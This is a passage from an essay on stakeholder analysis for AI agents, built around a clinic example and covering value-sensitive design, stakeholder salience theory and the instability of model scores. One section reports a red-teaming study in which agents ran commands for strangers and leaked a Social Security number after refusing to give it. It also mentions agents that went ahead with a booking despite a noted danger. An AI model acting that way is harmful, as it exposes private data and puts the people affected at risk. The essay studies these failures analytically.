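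That sixth criterion applies to any agent that asks questions before acting. If the clinic's agent checked with the office manager about every contact that might matter to somebody, she might approve the question about the 37 patients without reading it. A stakeholder prompt therefore has to help the agent decide which effects are worth raising. Such a prompt covers only part of value-sensitive design, because an agent that fills in a form before acting does conceptual work but interviews nobody.

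### From stakeholders to tensions between values

Friedman and colleagues suggest that designers start the conceptual work by identifying the direct and indirect stakeholders. Designers then list the benefits and harms for each group, match these to values, write a working definition of each value, and look for conflicts.

In the plaza project, the office workers benefited from a better mood. This corresponds to psychological welfare, and perhaps also to creativity, productivity and physical health, if mood affects those. The passers-by faced an invasion of privacy. Friedman and colleagues define privacy as a person's claim to determine what information about them other people receive. By this definition, the harm is that passers-by, who accept being seen by others in the plaza, had no say in whether their picture appeared in an office.

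The office workers' welfare conflicts with the privacy of the passers-by. The advice in value-sensitive design is to treat such a conflict as a constraint on the design, not as a choice between the two sides. Some office video systems already blur the picture so that colleagues can tell whether someone is there without seeing what they are doing. A similar change to the plaza camera might keep the water and sky but remove the faces. Where no design satisfies both sides, the stakeholders have to talk it through.

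A designer's guess about a harm can also be too crude. The chapter gives the example of a video system that would let families check on elderly relatives. If an elderly person objects to it, a designer might record a conflict between safety and privacy. But when an interviewer asks why she objects, she may say that she is happy for her family to know that she has visitors, and just doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. A system that reports a visit without showing the visitor could meet her objection.

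To help with the matching, Friedman and colleagues list 13 values that computer systems often involve, including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and freedom from bias, and warn that the list is incomplete. The 2017 survey adds that designers can misuse such a list by favouring its values over others that are equally important. A developer who copied the list into an agent's prompt would run the same risk.

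The order of steps is only a suggestion. Value-sensitive design is a formative framework, which means that it shapes what designers pay attention to but doesn't prescribe a procedure. Designers commit themselves to considering indirect stakeholders, for example, but choose for themselves how to find them and when to interview them. Friedman and colleagues say that no simple algorithm or checklist is enough to guide good practice. A prompt with five numbered steps is such a checklist, so it can include the method's questions but can't supply the skill that its inventors expect from the people who use it.

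### Value dams and flows

One part of the method resembles an algorithm. When stakeholders disagree about several design options, designers can apply a rule called value dams and flows. They first remove the value dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. They then give prominence to the value flows, which are remaining options that a good share of stakeholders find appealing. The threshold for a dam has usually been around 7% to 10% of stakeholders, but Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open research question.

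Suppose that 80% of people like feature X and 9% strongly object to it, while 55% like feature Y and 2% strongly object. X would win a vote, but with an 8% threshold for strong objections, the designers drop X and build Y.

Researchers have used the rule in at least three projects. In one, they showed patients with heart implants rough models of ways to keep the devices secure, including a bracelet bearing a password and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light, and eliminated the approaches patients found objectionable. In the study of phone software for parents, they used the rule to decide which data about teenagers the software should not collect. In the third, the designers of a large software company's internal knowledge base applied the rule to management policies as well as technical features.

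Adding up the cells of an ethical matrix can let many small gains outweigh one severe harm, and the rule avoids this. But it takes no account of why people object, so a tenth of stakeholders could block a useful feature out of prejudice or to protect their profits. It can also exclude every option, including changing nothing, since people may strongly object to each one.

The rule for value dams gives a definite answer only after somebody has decided whose views to count. Suppose the clinic had asked all 400 patients about the plan to archive their contacts, and only the 37 with a test due had strongly objected. That is 9.25% of the patients, so the plan would be a dam at a threshold of 7% but not at 10%. If the clinic had 5,000 patients and had asked all of them, the same 37 objectors would make up less than 1%. If it had asked only the patients with a test due, they would make up 100%.

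### Where the list of stakeholders ends

The definition of an indirect stakeholder doesn't limit who counts. Friedman and colleagues admit in the earlier chapter that for some designs one could probably claim every human being as an indirect stakeholder of some sort. As a rule of thumb, they prioritize people who feel strong effects and large groups that feel moderate ones. The 2017 survey recommends listing as many indirect groups as possible before setting priorities, and giving extra weight to strong effects that raise a moral issue. Designers should also give reasons for including a group and, just as importantly, for leaving one out.

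This advice is sensible, but it depends heavily on what designers already know. To decide which groups are strongly affected, they need some idea of the harms and benefits, which they don't list until the next step. They can address this by going through the steps twice, but a group whose problem nobody has noticed will look weakly affected both times. An agent that describes the clinic's patients as "inactive" has a reason to leave them out, and it would find the 37 only by looking up which tests were due.

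In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues say that prioritising indirect stakeholders particularly needs new methods, including ways to justify the "difficult decision to set some aside". Other formulations of value-sensitive design give priority only to people whom a technology "significantly" implicates, which leaves the analyst to decide what is significant.

### A prison owner and an alien legislator

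Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test the definition by following it to its logical consequences. They imagine a tool that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend, which judges use in sentencing. They reduce the position of value-sensitive design to two premises:

1. A person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the tool or it affects them.
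2. Designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

A judge interacts with the tool, so designers should value the judge's perspective. But the owner of a for-profit prison also qualifies as a stakeholder, because if the tool overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and the owner will make more money. Ajmani and colleagues call the definition over-inclusive because they think that most people would balk at consulting the owner and that the definition gives designers no grounds for refusing.

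They also think that it leaves out people who belong. A legislator may never touch the tool. One could reply that it affects her through her voters, but this would not apply to a legislator with a seat for life. One could also reply that she might end up in court herself, but that would make everybody a stakeholder, and a corrupt legislator a more important one than an honest one. To avoid these complications, they imagine a divine alien legislator. The people of Earth have legitimately elected this being, which lives light years away and is indifferent to what happens here. No system on Earth can affect it, so under the first premise it isn't a stakeholder, although many people would think designers should consider its view.

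The objection about the prison owner depends mainly on the second premise, which is stronger than anything Friedman and colleagues need. A designer can list the owner as someone the tool affects and still give no weight to his wish for more prisoners. Listing him is even useful, because knowing that somebody profits from overestimated risk is a good reason to check for it. Ajmani and colleagues don't expect designers to consult prison owners, but they complain that nothing in the concept explains why designers shouldn't. This narrower complaint seems right, because the rule of thumb gives priority to strong effects, and the owner's income depends heavily on sentencing.

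The alien is a weaker counterexample. If its view matters, that is because it has the authority to decide whether courts may use the tool, and designers can respect that authority without calling the alien a stakeholder.

Ajmani and colleagues then try two repairs. The first, taken from management research, counts only legitimate stakeholders, those to whom the tool (strictly, the people who make and use it) has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, because they stipulate that nobody owes him anything beyond basic rights. It includes the alien because it was elected, but their proof has no premise connecting its election to an obligation. Voters gave the alien power over the tool, which is different from the tool owing it something.

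The second repair keeps the original definition and adds a priority rule from critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how institutions sustain racial inequality. Designers put the perspectives of systematically marginalised people first, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority takes precedence over the prison owner. The definition still includes the owner and excludes the alien. This repair has the advantage of making designers state openly which moral theory they are using to rank stakeholders.

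Either repair could fail at the clinic. The company that sends the clinic's reminders will lose a little revenue if the agent archives 400 contacts, so its position resembles the prison owner's on a small scale. It probably has a contract with the clinic, so it would pass the legitimacy test. The 37 patients would also pass, because the clinic owes them care, but the test wouldn't show which of the two claims is more important.

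### Who counts as a user when an agent acts

The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders assumes that designers know what the system is and who interacts with it. With an agent, both can change from one task to the next. A patient is a direct stakeholder when the clinic's agent writes to her, because she reads its output, but an indirect one when it archives her contact and she receives nothing. If "the system" includes the messaging service as well as the agent, she was a direct stakeholder while the reminders arrived, and the agent made her an indirect one by archiving her contact.

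It therefore makes more sense to sort people into direct and indirect stakeholders for each action than once for the whole system. The person who gives the instruction is a user, and anyone who receives a message, booking or document from the agent interacts with its output. The remaining people are those whose records the agent reads, changes or deletes without contacting them. They are easily overlooked because they take no part in the exchange, so a prompt could have the agent check whose information each action uses or changes and whether that person will find out.

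In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with a handful of agents that had email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own machines, often trying to make them fail. The paper distinguishes the owner, who sets up an agent and controls it, from non-owners, who interact with it but lack that authority, and from the provider, the company that supplies the model. It concludes that current agents lack an explicit stakeholder model, meaning a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it deals with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes to each.

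In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Some ran file commands for strangers as long as the request didn't look harmful. One refused a researcher's request for a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it. Shapira and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that language models receive instructions and data in the same form, so an agent can't verify a line in the prompt that names the owner.

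The study was exploratory and the researchers were looking for failures, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Some agents also resisted pressure, for example by repeatedly refusing to forge the sender of an email. "No stakeholder model" is an interpretation of what the agents did. An agent might have represented the people involved well enough and still failed to act on it, like the agents Zhou and colleagues observed, which noted a danger to a client and went ahead with her booking.

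Shapira and colleagues' diagnosis also combines two problems that call for different solutions: telling who is speaking and working out whom an action affects. Better authentication may help with the first, but it does not help with the second. At the clinic, the office manager is who she claims to be, and her request is genuine. The 37 patients say nothing, so an agent that satisfies whoever speaks to it will neglect them however well it checks identities. In the vocabulary of value-sensitive design, owners and non-owners are both direct stakeholders because they interact with the agent, but the patients do not interact with it and belong to neither group.

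### Sorting the clinic's parties

For the single action of archiving all 400 contacts, the sorting might look like this.

| Party | Role | Effect of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Direct: gives the task and reads the result | A lower messaging bill |
| Reception staff | Direct: work with the contact list afterwards | A shorter list, and perhaps calls from puzzled patients |
| 37 patients with a test due | Indirect | They may miss the test |
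| 363 other patients | Indirect | They lose reminders that most of them don't need |
| Doctors who ordered the tests | Indirect | Results may not arrive |
| Messaging company | Indirect | Slightly less revenue |

Dividing stakeholders into direct and indirect would by itself put all the patients in a single row, with the loss of reminders as the effect. Friedman and colleagues recommend looking for subgroups within each category, which is necessary here to separate the 37 from the 363. The agent can do this only by checking each contact against the list of tests due, which the clinic's records allow. A person can also be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. If a receptionist is one of the 37, she may notice her own name on the archived list, but the other 36 would not have that chance.

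The agent can learn little about how much each party matters from the label "indirect", since it covers both a patient who may miss a test and a company that loses the price of some text messages. The label is more useful as a warning that these parties may not know anything has changed, so the agent can't treat their silence as agreement and has to look for harm to them before it acts.

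## Ranking stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency

Stakeholder salience theory goes further than the label "indirect" because it sorts stakeholders into seven classes and gives each class a level of priority. An agent could use this ranking to decide whose interests to consider first. But the ranking describes how much attention managers give stakeholders, which doesn't establish that an agent should do the same.

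Mitchell, Agle and Wood's *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997) starts from R. Edward Freeman's definition of a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives. This excludes almost nobody, and the paper lists more than two dozen definitions. Some scholars count only people who have a contract with the firm, and others only groups that the firm needs in order to survive. Clarkson (1994) also counted "involuntary" stakeholders, whom a firm's activities put at risk. The 37 patients at the clinic fit Clarkson's definition well but are not stakeholders if the test is whether the clinic could survive without them. A later systematic review covered 593 definitions. A prompt that just tells an agent to "list the stakeholders" therefore leaves the agent to decide who counts as one.

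Mitchell and colleagues chose Freeman's broad definition of a stakeholder to avoid excluding anyone in advance. They then looked for the attributes that explain which stakeholders managers notice.

### The three attributes

A party has power over a firm if it has, or can get, the means to impose its will. The means can be coercive (force or restraint), utilitarian (money and goods) or normative (prestige and other symbols). A person with a loaded gun, a customer with a large budget and a campaigner who can attract the news media all have power.

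Mitchell and colleagues take their definition of legitimacy from Mark Suchman, who describes it as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some social system of norms and beliefs. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what a society accepts, which may differ from what is right.

Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention. A claim is urgent only if the stakeholder would find a delay unacceptable (time sensitivity) and regards the claim as highly important (criticality). Stakeholders may regard a claim as critical because they expect the firm to keep providing something of great value, as employees expect their pay.

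Power and legitimacy often go together, but not always. Minority shareholders in a company that a few people control have a legitimate claim but little power. Corporate raiders have plenty of power but no legitimacy in the eyes of the managers they threaten.

### Seven classes of stakeholder

Mitchell and colleagues treat each attribute as either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A party with none is not a stakeholder. The other seven combinations each have a name, and salience rises with the number of attributes that managers perceive. The examples in this table come from the 1997 article.

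| Class | Attributes | Salience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | Dismissed employees who could sue |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | A soup kitchen that receives a firm's donations |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A lone picketer who blames the firm for the end of the world |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Moderate | Major creditors with a representative on the board |
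| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Moderate | Employees who sabotage production |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Moderate | Residents near the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill |
| Definitive | All three | High | Shareholders who remove the managers after the share price collapses |

Managers may not even notice stakeholders with only one of the three attributes. Stakeholders with two tend to expect something and to be more active, so managers respond to them more. When a stakeholder has all three, managers have a clear and immediate reason to put that stakeholder first.

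Salience depends only on how many attributes a stakeholder has, so saboteurs and the residents of an oil-polluted coast both rank as moderate. Mitchell and colleagues were "very uncomfortable" about including dangerous stakeholders, but did so because managers can't prepare for a threat they fail to identify. They insisted that identifying such people doesn't mean acknowledging them. The scheme makes sense as a map of the people a firm has to deal with, but an agent that used it as a list of whose interests to protect would give the saboteurs and the residents equal priority.

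### Managers' perceptions, and how a stakeholder changes class

Managers decide which stakeholders are salient, and they may be wrong about who has power or whose claim is urgent. Stakeholders can also be wrong about their own position, or know that they have power and choose not to use it. Power, legitimacy and urgency also change over time. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, local residents, seabirds and marine mammals had urgent and legitimate claims but little or no power over Exxon. They gained power only when the Alaska state government and the courts took up their cause.

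Mitchell and colleagues also trace the African National Congress (ANC) through several classes. At first it had an urgent claim but no power, and South Africa's ruling culture and government did not see it as legitimate. This made it a demanding stakeholder, a class they compare to mosquitoes buzzing in managers' ears. It became a dangerous stakeholder when it used coercion, a dependent one when it gave up coercion and gained legitimacy abroad, and a definitive one when investors in multinational companies supported it.

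This is a plausible account of when companies began to pay attention, but it would be an appalling account of whose claim deserved attention, since the demand for an end to apartheid was as just when companies ignored it as when their shareholders took it up. The theory's idea of legitimacy couldn't show that the demand was just, because it reflects a society's norms, and here the society's rulers were the problem.

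### What later tests found

*Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reviews 57 articles, 13 of which tested the theory's main proposition at a single point in time. These tests generally support it. For example, Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999) surveyed chief executives and found a strong direct relationship between the three attributes and salience. Another 14 articles looked at how stakeholders change over time, but mostly through case studies. The reviewers knew of only one study, written by two of them, that had tested the relationship itself over time.

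Researchers agree less about which attribute matters most. The 1999 survey found that urgency was one of the best predictors of salience. In a 2007 comparison of case studies, Parent and Deephouse ranked power first, then urgency, then legitimacy. They also found that most stakeholders moved between the definitive, dominant and dormant classes, all of which have power. Groups without power may rarely have come to the managers' attention. An agent that learned to copy these managers would give the least importance to legitimacy, the only attribute connected to morality.

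According to another study in the review, by Harvey and Schaefer, stakeholders are less likely to make claims on a company if its managers don't perceive them as having power, legitimacy or urgency. Managers could then continue to overlook these stakeholders because their silence seems to confirm that they have no pressing claim.

Researchers have proposed four more attributes: proximity, frequency of contact, status and organisation. Ali proposed organisation because managers may not recognise groups with legitimate claims until those groups have a collective voice. The 37 patients don't know one another or know that they are a group, so organisation would count against them too.

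These studies show whom managers attend to, but not whether those are the right people. Khurram and colleagues argue that managers can overestimate or underestimate a stakeholder, and found almost no research on such mistakes.

### From what managers do to what an agent should do

Someone who wants an agent to rank stakeholders by salience might argue as follows.

1. An agent can't give equal attention to everyone its actions affect, so it needs a way to rank them.
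2. Managers face the same problem, and they rank stakeholders by perceived power, legitimacy and urgency.
3. An agent that works for an organisation should rank stakeholders as the organisation's managers do.
4. Therefore, the agent should rank stakeholders by perceived power, legitimacy and urgency.

Readers can easily move from the second premise to the conclusion without noticing that the third is needed. *The Stakeholder Salience Model and How to Use It*, on the project-management website Rebel's Guide to PM, explains salience as how much priority "you should give" a stakeholder. Even Khurram and colleagues write that managers "should pay" particular attention to various stakeholders when summarising an assumption that, in the original article, is about the attention managers do give.

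Mitchell and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion. They say their typology rests on a "normative assumption" that the three attributes identify the entities to which managers should pay attention. But on the order of priority, they write that they "do not argue that managers should pay attention to this or that class". So they make a normative claim about which entities deserve attention, but not about how to rank them. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (2021), a review of the theory's influence, still presents the task as explaining how managers identify stakeholders and assess their salience.

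The premise about limited attention is true of managers but less so of agents. The clinic's agent could compare 400 contacts with the list of tests due with very little effort. The office manager's time is scarce, so the agent has to be selective about what it brings to her, but it can check much more than it reports. Studies testing the premise about managers' behaviour give it reasonable support.

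The argument therefore depends on the claim that an agent should rank stakeholders as managers do. This could mean copying managers' current ranking, including their oversights. The clinic's manager hasn't thought about the 37 patients, so the agent wouldn't think about them either. Or it could mean using the ranking managers would want if they knew the facts. That is a much better aim, but it departs from salience theory. If somebody told the manager that 37 patients might miss a test, she would presumably want to know how serious the tests were, not how much trouble each patient could cause.

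Suppose one of the 37 sits on the clinic's board. She and the patient next to her on the list are due for the same test, and missing it would have the same consequences for both. If managers recognise both claims as legitimate and urgent, the board member has all three attributes and ranks high, while the other patient ranks moderate. They differ only in power, which has no bearing on how badly either of them needs the test. Few people would defend this ranking for a doctor's receptionist, and it is no better for an agent.

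Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger reason for paying attention to power. A powerful group can disrupt a firm so badly that the firm can't meet legitimate claims and may not survive, so managers who want to protect legitimate interests have to know who has power. This argument is right, and it applies to agents too. If the messaging company could suspend its service over an unpaid bill, all the clinic's patients might lose their reminders, and the agent should take that into account.

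But here the company's power matters because of what the company might do to patients, and it doesn't give the company's own interests more weight. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a survey of that field, draws a similar distinction between instrumental approaches, which consider stakeholders because of the firm's own aims, and normative approaches, which treat stakeholders' interests as valuable in themselves. An agent can consider a stakeholder's power when forecasting consequences without using it to decide whose harm is worse.

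The agents that Shapira and colleagues observed already tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or coercively, and an instruction to rank stakeholders by power and urgency would turn that weakness into a rule. Leaving out legitimacy makes the problem worse, but legitimacy is hard to judge. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of the supply chains behind AI systems, adopts all three attributes but then works only with power and urgency, because these supply chains are too new for settled views of legitimacy. Discretionary stakeholders, who have only legitimacy, therefore disappear from the analysis.

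### Are the 37 patients dependent or only discretionary?

The clinic ordered the tests, so the 37 patients plainly have a legitimate claim to hear about them. They have little power over the clinic, because they could complain or move to another practice only if they knew what had happened. Their class therefore depends on whether their claim is urgent.

On the strict definition, the claim probably isn't urgent. It may be time-sensitive, since a late test can do harm, but the stakeholder must also see the claim as critical, and these patients don't know that anything is wrong. They would therefore be discretionary stakeholders with low salience, like the soup kitchen. Mitchell and colleagues say that managers are under "absolutely no pressure" to engage with such stakeholders, although they can choose to. Reminding patients about tests that the clinic itself ordered would then be a kind of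 charity.

But an example in the same article supports the opposite answer. People living near a nuclear reactor that is about to melt down have a "serious claim", even though they may not realise how little time is left and so may do nothing. Mitchell and colleagues use this example to show that people can misperceive urgency, which implies that a claim can be urgent without the claimant noticing. The 37 patients are in a similar position, though the stakes are smaller. Some may also be relying on the clinic to remind them, and that kind of expectation makes a relationship critical to a stakeholder. On this reading, the patients are dependent stakeholders with moderate salience.

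The second answer seems better, because a test's urgency depends on the patient's health and not on whether she has heard about it. But it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the stakeholder must regard the claim as critical, so the theory doesn't settle the matter. The theory doesn't help the patients much either, because salience depends on what managers perceive, and the office manager perceives 400 inactive contacts. To her, the 37 are at best discretionary stakeholders, whatever their true class.

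Even if the agent classified the 37 correctly, others would rank as high or higher. The office manager is a dominant stakeholder because she has authority over the agent and a legitimate reason to cut costs. If she wants the bill down by Friday, she becomes definitive. The messaging company is also dominant because it has a contract and some ability to withhold its service. It therefore ranks level with the 37 if they are dependent and above them if they are discretionary.

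### Neville, Bell and Whitwell's revision

In 2011 Benjamin Neville, Simon Bell and Gregory Whitwell proposed three changes to the theory. They argued that urgency is irrelevant to identifying stakeholders, that legitimacy should mean mainly the moral legitimacy of the stakeholder's claim, and that salience should vary with the degree of each attribute. Mitchell and colleagues had acknowledged that the attributes come in degrees but treated them as present or absent for simplicity.

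Khurram and colleagues report the reasoning behind the first two changes. Urgency alone isn't enough to make someone a stakeholder, so the lone picketer would drop off the list. The second change keeps only moral legitimacy from the types Suchman had distinguished. People grant pragmatic legitimacy to those who offer them something useful in exchange, but the ability to provide or withhold something useful is already a form of power, so a stakeholder who has it would score twice for the same thing. Cognitive legitimacy is excluded because it concerns how much thought a judgement takes, not what the judgement is.

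Khurram and colleagues agree only in part. They think pragmatic legitimacy shouldn't be dropped entirely, because it also covers the perception that a stakeholder is honest and trustworthy. They also want to keep urgency, and they say its degree shows in how persistently and assertively a stakeholder engages with the firm. By that measure, the 37 patients would rank low on urgency, because they aren't engaging with the clinic at all.

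The patients would fare better under the revised theory than under the original. They couldn't be left off the list for lack of awareness, and their moral claim on the clinic is strong. The messaging company's claim to future income rests mostly on exchange, so it would count for less. If nobody perceives the urgency, the original theory puts all 400 patients in the same class, because each has a legitimate claim and nothing else. Allowing for degrees of legitimacy helps to separate the 37 from the other 363, since a claim to hear about an overdue test is stronger than a claim to a routine message.

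But the revision corrects a theory of how managers behave, and it keeps power as an attribute, so the patient on the clinic's board would still rank above the others. A developer could take the moral legitimacy of claims from the revision and leave out power, but the instruction would then no longer be a salience ranking.

### Using low power as a reason to look closer

If managers tend to overlook people without power, a developer could also have the agent treat low power as a reason to look more closely. Before acting, the agent would ask which affected parties would find out in time and be able to object, and check the records of those who wouldn't. The clinic's manager would notice if the bill didn't fall, and the messaging company would notice if its income fell. The 400 patients wouldn't know to object, so the agent would check them against the list of tests due and find the 37.

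In value-sensitive design, designers need some idea of the harm before they know where to look. Here the agent only has to notice that a group can't speak up, and it can often tell this from the action itself. It would check all 400 records but raise only 37 names with the manager.

One objection to reversing the ranking is that salience theory doesn't support it. The theory predicts that people with little power get less attention, but doesn't imply that they should get more, so that norm needs another source. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites the priority that critical race theory gives to marginalised groups, which Ajmani and colleagues also tried. A developer who doesn't accept that priority might see no reason to reverse the ranking.

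The objection is right about where the norm comes from. But ranking people by power also assumes a norm, roughly that the interests of influential people matter more, which is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary management practice. The reversed use needs only a modest norm, that people facing equal harm should have an equal chance of avoiding it. Powerful people often protect themselves by complaining, so an agent's mistakes about them tend to be discovered, while mistakes about people who can't complain may never be. To give both groups the same protection, the agent has to check more carefully on behalf of those without power. Salience theory predicts whom managers will miss, and the norm comes from ordinary morality.

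Low power alone doesn't justify a closer look, though. A company that sends the clinic junk mail has little power over whether the agent blocks its address, but it has no good claim to stay unblocked. The agent therefore has to consider moral legitimacy too, much as Neville and his colleagues proposed. A stranger could also pretend to be helpless to get an agent to hand over information, so the closer look should mean consulting records that the clinic already trusts, not giving in to whoever sounds most vulnerable.

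Once the agent has found the people it might have missed, someone still has to weigh their interests. One option is to weight each party by what it stands to lose instead of by its power. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on how groups of agents can authorise decisions, weights parties by their stakes so that a large group with little exposure doesn't automatically override a smaller one that bears the consequences. At the clinic, this would stop small savings on 363 contacts from outweighing 37 missed tests. But the paper acknowledges that stakes can be uncertain or impossible to compare, that people may misreport them strategically, and that measuring them in money can miss dignity, rights or irreversible harm. It adds that weighting doesn't replace side constraints, limits that hold whatever the totals.

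An agent may also not fully follow a reversed ranking, because models come with their own priorities. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) had language models rank stakeholders in business decisions and converted the rankings into weights. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards chosen values. The training shifted the implied priorities but did not make them neutral. Park concludes that a company that buys a model also gets the vendor's priorities, which better prompting can't fully undo.

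The before-and-after comparison covers a single open-weight model, and for commercial models Park could only infer the constraint from how little their recommendations changed. The reversed use may also be less prone to the problem, since it tells the agent which records to check and doesn't ask it to rank by importance. A developer would still have to test whether what the agent finds in the patients' records changes its plan.

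## Which steps a program or model can carry out

An agent that checks on behalf of people who can't object needs specific instructions on what to look up and record. None of the three methods supplies these, but each can be broken into steps, and software has helped with some of them for years. Mepham and colleagues report that the University of Nottingham funded an interactive computer model of the ethical matrix in 2001. Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare charity, later commissioned a website for students with simplified theory and test cases such as chicken and salmon farming. An agent would also have to make the judgements.

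The table below covers steps from all three methods. "Code" means a fixed program without a language model, and "accountable person" means someone who must justify the result and answer for it.

| Step | Input | Output | Who can do it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the parties | The planned action and the records it touches | Named groups | Code for people whose records change, a model for the rest | Compare with cases where people already know the parties |
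| Sort direct from indirect | The parties and a log of who sends and receives | A label for each party | Code if the log is complete, otherwise a model | Compare with the log |
| Specify the cells | A party, a principle and the case | A sentence on what the principle requires | A model can draft, an accountable person approves | Ask members of the group |
| Gather evidence | The specification | Records, or "unknown" | Code for the lookup, a model to choose what to look up | Open the records |
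| Compare with the status quo | Present facts and the planned action | The expected change | Code for stored data, a model for forecasts | Try the action on a copy, or look afterwards |
| Score | The expected change | −2 to +2, or "don't know" | A model or a person | Repeat, reverse the scale, compare with people's scores |
| Class by salience | Yes or no for power, legitimacy and urgency | A class and a level of priority | Code | Recalculate, then question the three answers |
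| Apply a dam threshold | Strong objections, number of people asked, threshold | The options to drop | Code | Recalculate, then question who took part |
| Weigh | The filled cells | A judgement | Only an accountable person | Examine the reasons |

### Easy rules with disputed inputs

The rules for salience and value dams are the easiest to program. Each takes one line:

```
priority = ["none", "low", "moderate", "high"][power + legitimacy + urgency]
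dam      = strong_objections / people_asked >= threshold
```

In the first line, each attribute is 1 if the party has it and 0 if it doesn't. Designers drop the option when the second line is true.

A program will apply both rules correctly to any inputs, including bad ones. For the 37 patients with a test due, the first line gives "low" or "moderate" depending on whether a claim can be urgent when the claimant doesn't know about it. The second line's result depends on which patients the clinic asks, and checking the program can't settle either question.

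Once the cells are full, a program has the inputs for weighing, but none of the three methods has a rule for turning them into a decision. A developer can invent one by giving each cell a weight and adding up the results, which Mepham and colleagues rule out for the matrix. The program would then appear to weigh the clinic's savings against missed tests, but the developer would have done the weighing in advance, perhaps without thinking about a clinic.

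Developers can code a weaker rule that stops the agent and calls for a person whenever an action would harm someone who can't object. The rule doesn't choose between options, but it still involves a little weighing, because developers must judge which harms deserve a person's time. The clinic's manager might judge this differently.

### Steps that a model can draft

No fixed rule covers listing parties, specifying cells or forecasting effects, but these steps do not need a person at every turn. Friedman and colleagues suggest that designers first identify stakeholders by analysis, then confirm or revise the result by studying the people concerned. A model can do the analysis in seconds, but an agent about to act usually has no time to study people, so a developer has to do that beforehand or skip it.

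Friedman and colleagues recommend separating the values a project explicitly supports, the designers' personal values and the stakeholders' values. The template below therefore gives a source for each specification, such as clinic policy or the model's own draft, to show whose values it expresses. Mepham and colleagues advise small groups to get professional advice on ethical theory when they choose the parties and specify the principles. It makes sense for a developer to do this once, at design time, and to let the model draft a specification only for a party that nobody foresaw.

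Evidence needs a source too. The manual says that people may reasonably distrust a company's data about its own product, and that users should note such doubts in the cells. Similarly, the clinic's agent got the label "inactive" from an office that wants a lower bill. The manual also counts practical knowledge as evidence, and some of this may not be in any record. For example, a receptionist may know that one of the patients has moved in with her daughter.

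### How steady a model's scores are

Nearly any model will produce a score from −2 to +2 on request, but the score might be different if the developer asked in a slightly different way. Studies in 2025 and 2026, mostly using reviews, online comments and chatbot answers, often found that such differences changed between a tenth and a quarter of scores.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models rate texts on 16 scales, including the matrix's −2 to +2. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length, moved scores by about a tenth of the full range on average, which would be 0.4 of a point on the matrix's scale. It also moved about 20% of texts from one category (low, middle or high) to another. Replacing a whole-number scale that has negative values with one that doesn't, as a developer might replace −2 to +2 with 1 to 5, changed the category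 of 16.3% of texts. A detailed rubric made almost no difference.

The matrix may do better than that average. Ratings of sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, changed category in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 29% to 40% for toxicity, which runs from none to a lot. A matrix cell runs from "strongly infringe" to "strongly respect", so it is more like sentiment. A cell that records only harm, like those in the Norwegian salmon matrix, is more like toxicity, and negative numbers may make a model's ratings less reliable there. But toxicity was the only one-sided quality that Jo and colleagues tested, so it may be harder to rate for other reasons.

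Researchers can also reverse a scale so that 1 means excellent and 5 means terrible. A model that follows the meaning of the labels should change the number and keep the judgement. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten leading models on 200 sentences from movie reviews and found that reversal changed 8.5% to 19.5% of the judgements. When the models ran with their usual randomness, repeating the same prompt changed up to 16% of ratings, and for four of the ten models the effect of reversal was not clearly larger than this noise. Scales with fewer points gave more accurate and more stable ratings. Jo and colleagues found less benefit from short scales, because switching between whole numbers and decimals changed the category of 18% to 20% of texts however many points the scale had.

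A model can look reliable because it repeats its scores, even if those scores change when the scoring scale is reversed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, compared reversing the scale with repeating the same prompt for seven models on five sets of texts. In 34 of the 35 combinations, a model agreed with its own earlier scores less often after a reversal than after a repeat. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time after a repeat and 80.8% after a reversal, compared with 86.2% and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. A developer who tested both models by running the same prompt twice would choose Gemma, although its scores depend much more on the direction of the scale.

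Kim and colleagues recommend scoring in both directions and averaging the results, which takes one extra pass. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), a study using a moral questionnaire, also averages the two, because there was no way to tell which direction was closer to the model's real profile.

Changes to a prompt's format or sentence structure can also affect a model's judgments. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reordered the list of scores, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, without changing what each score meant. Between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, mostly by a single point, though some of this may be noise. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), swapping in synonyms shifted a model's annotations by about 3 percentage points, which was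 not statistically significant, while restructuring the clauses shifted them by 8 to 28 points.

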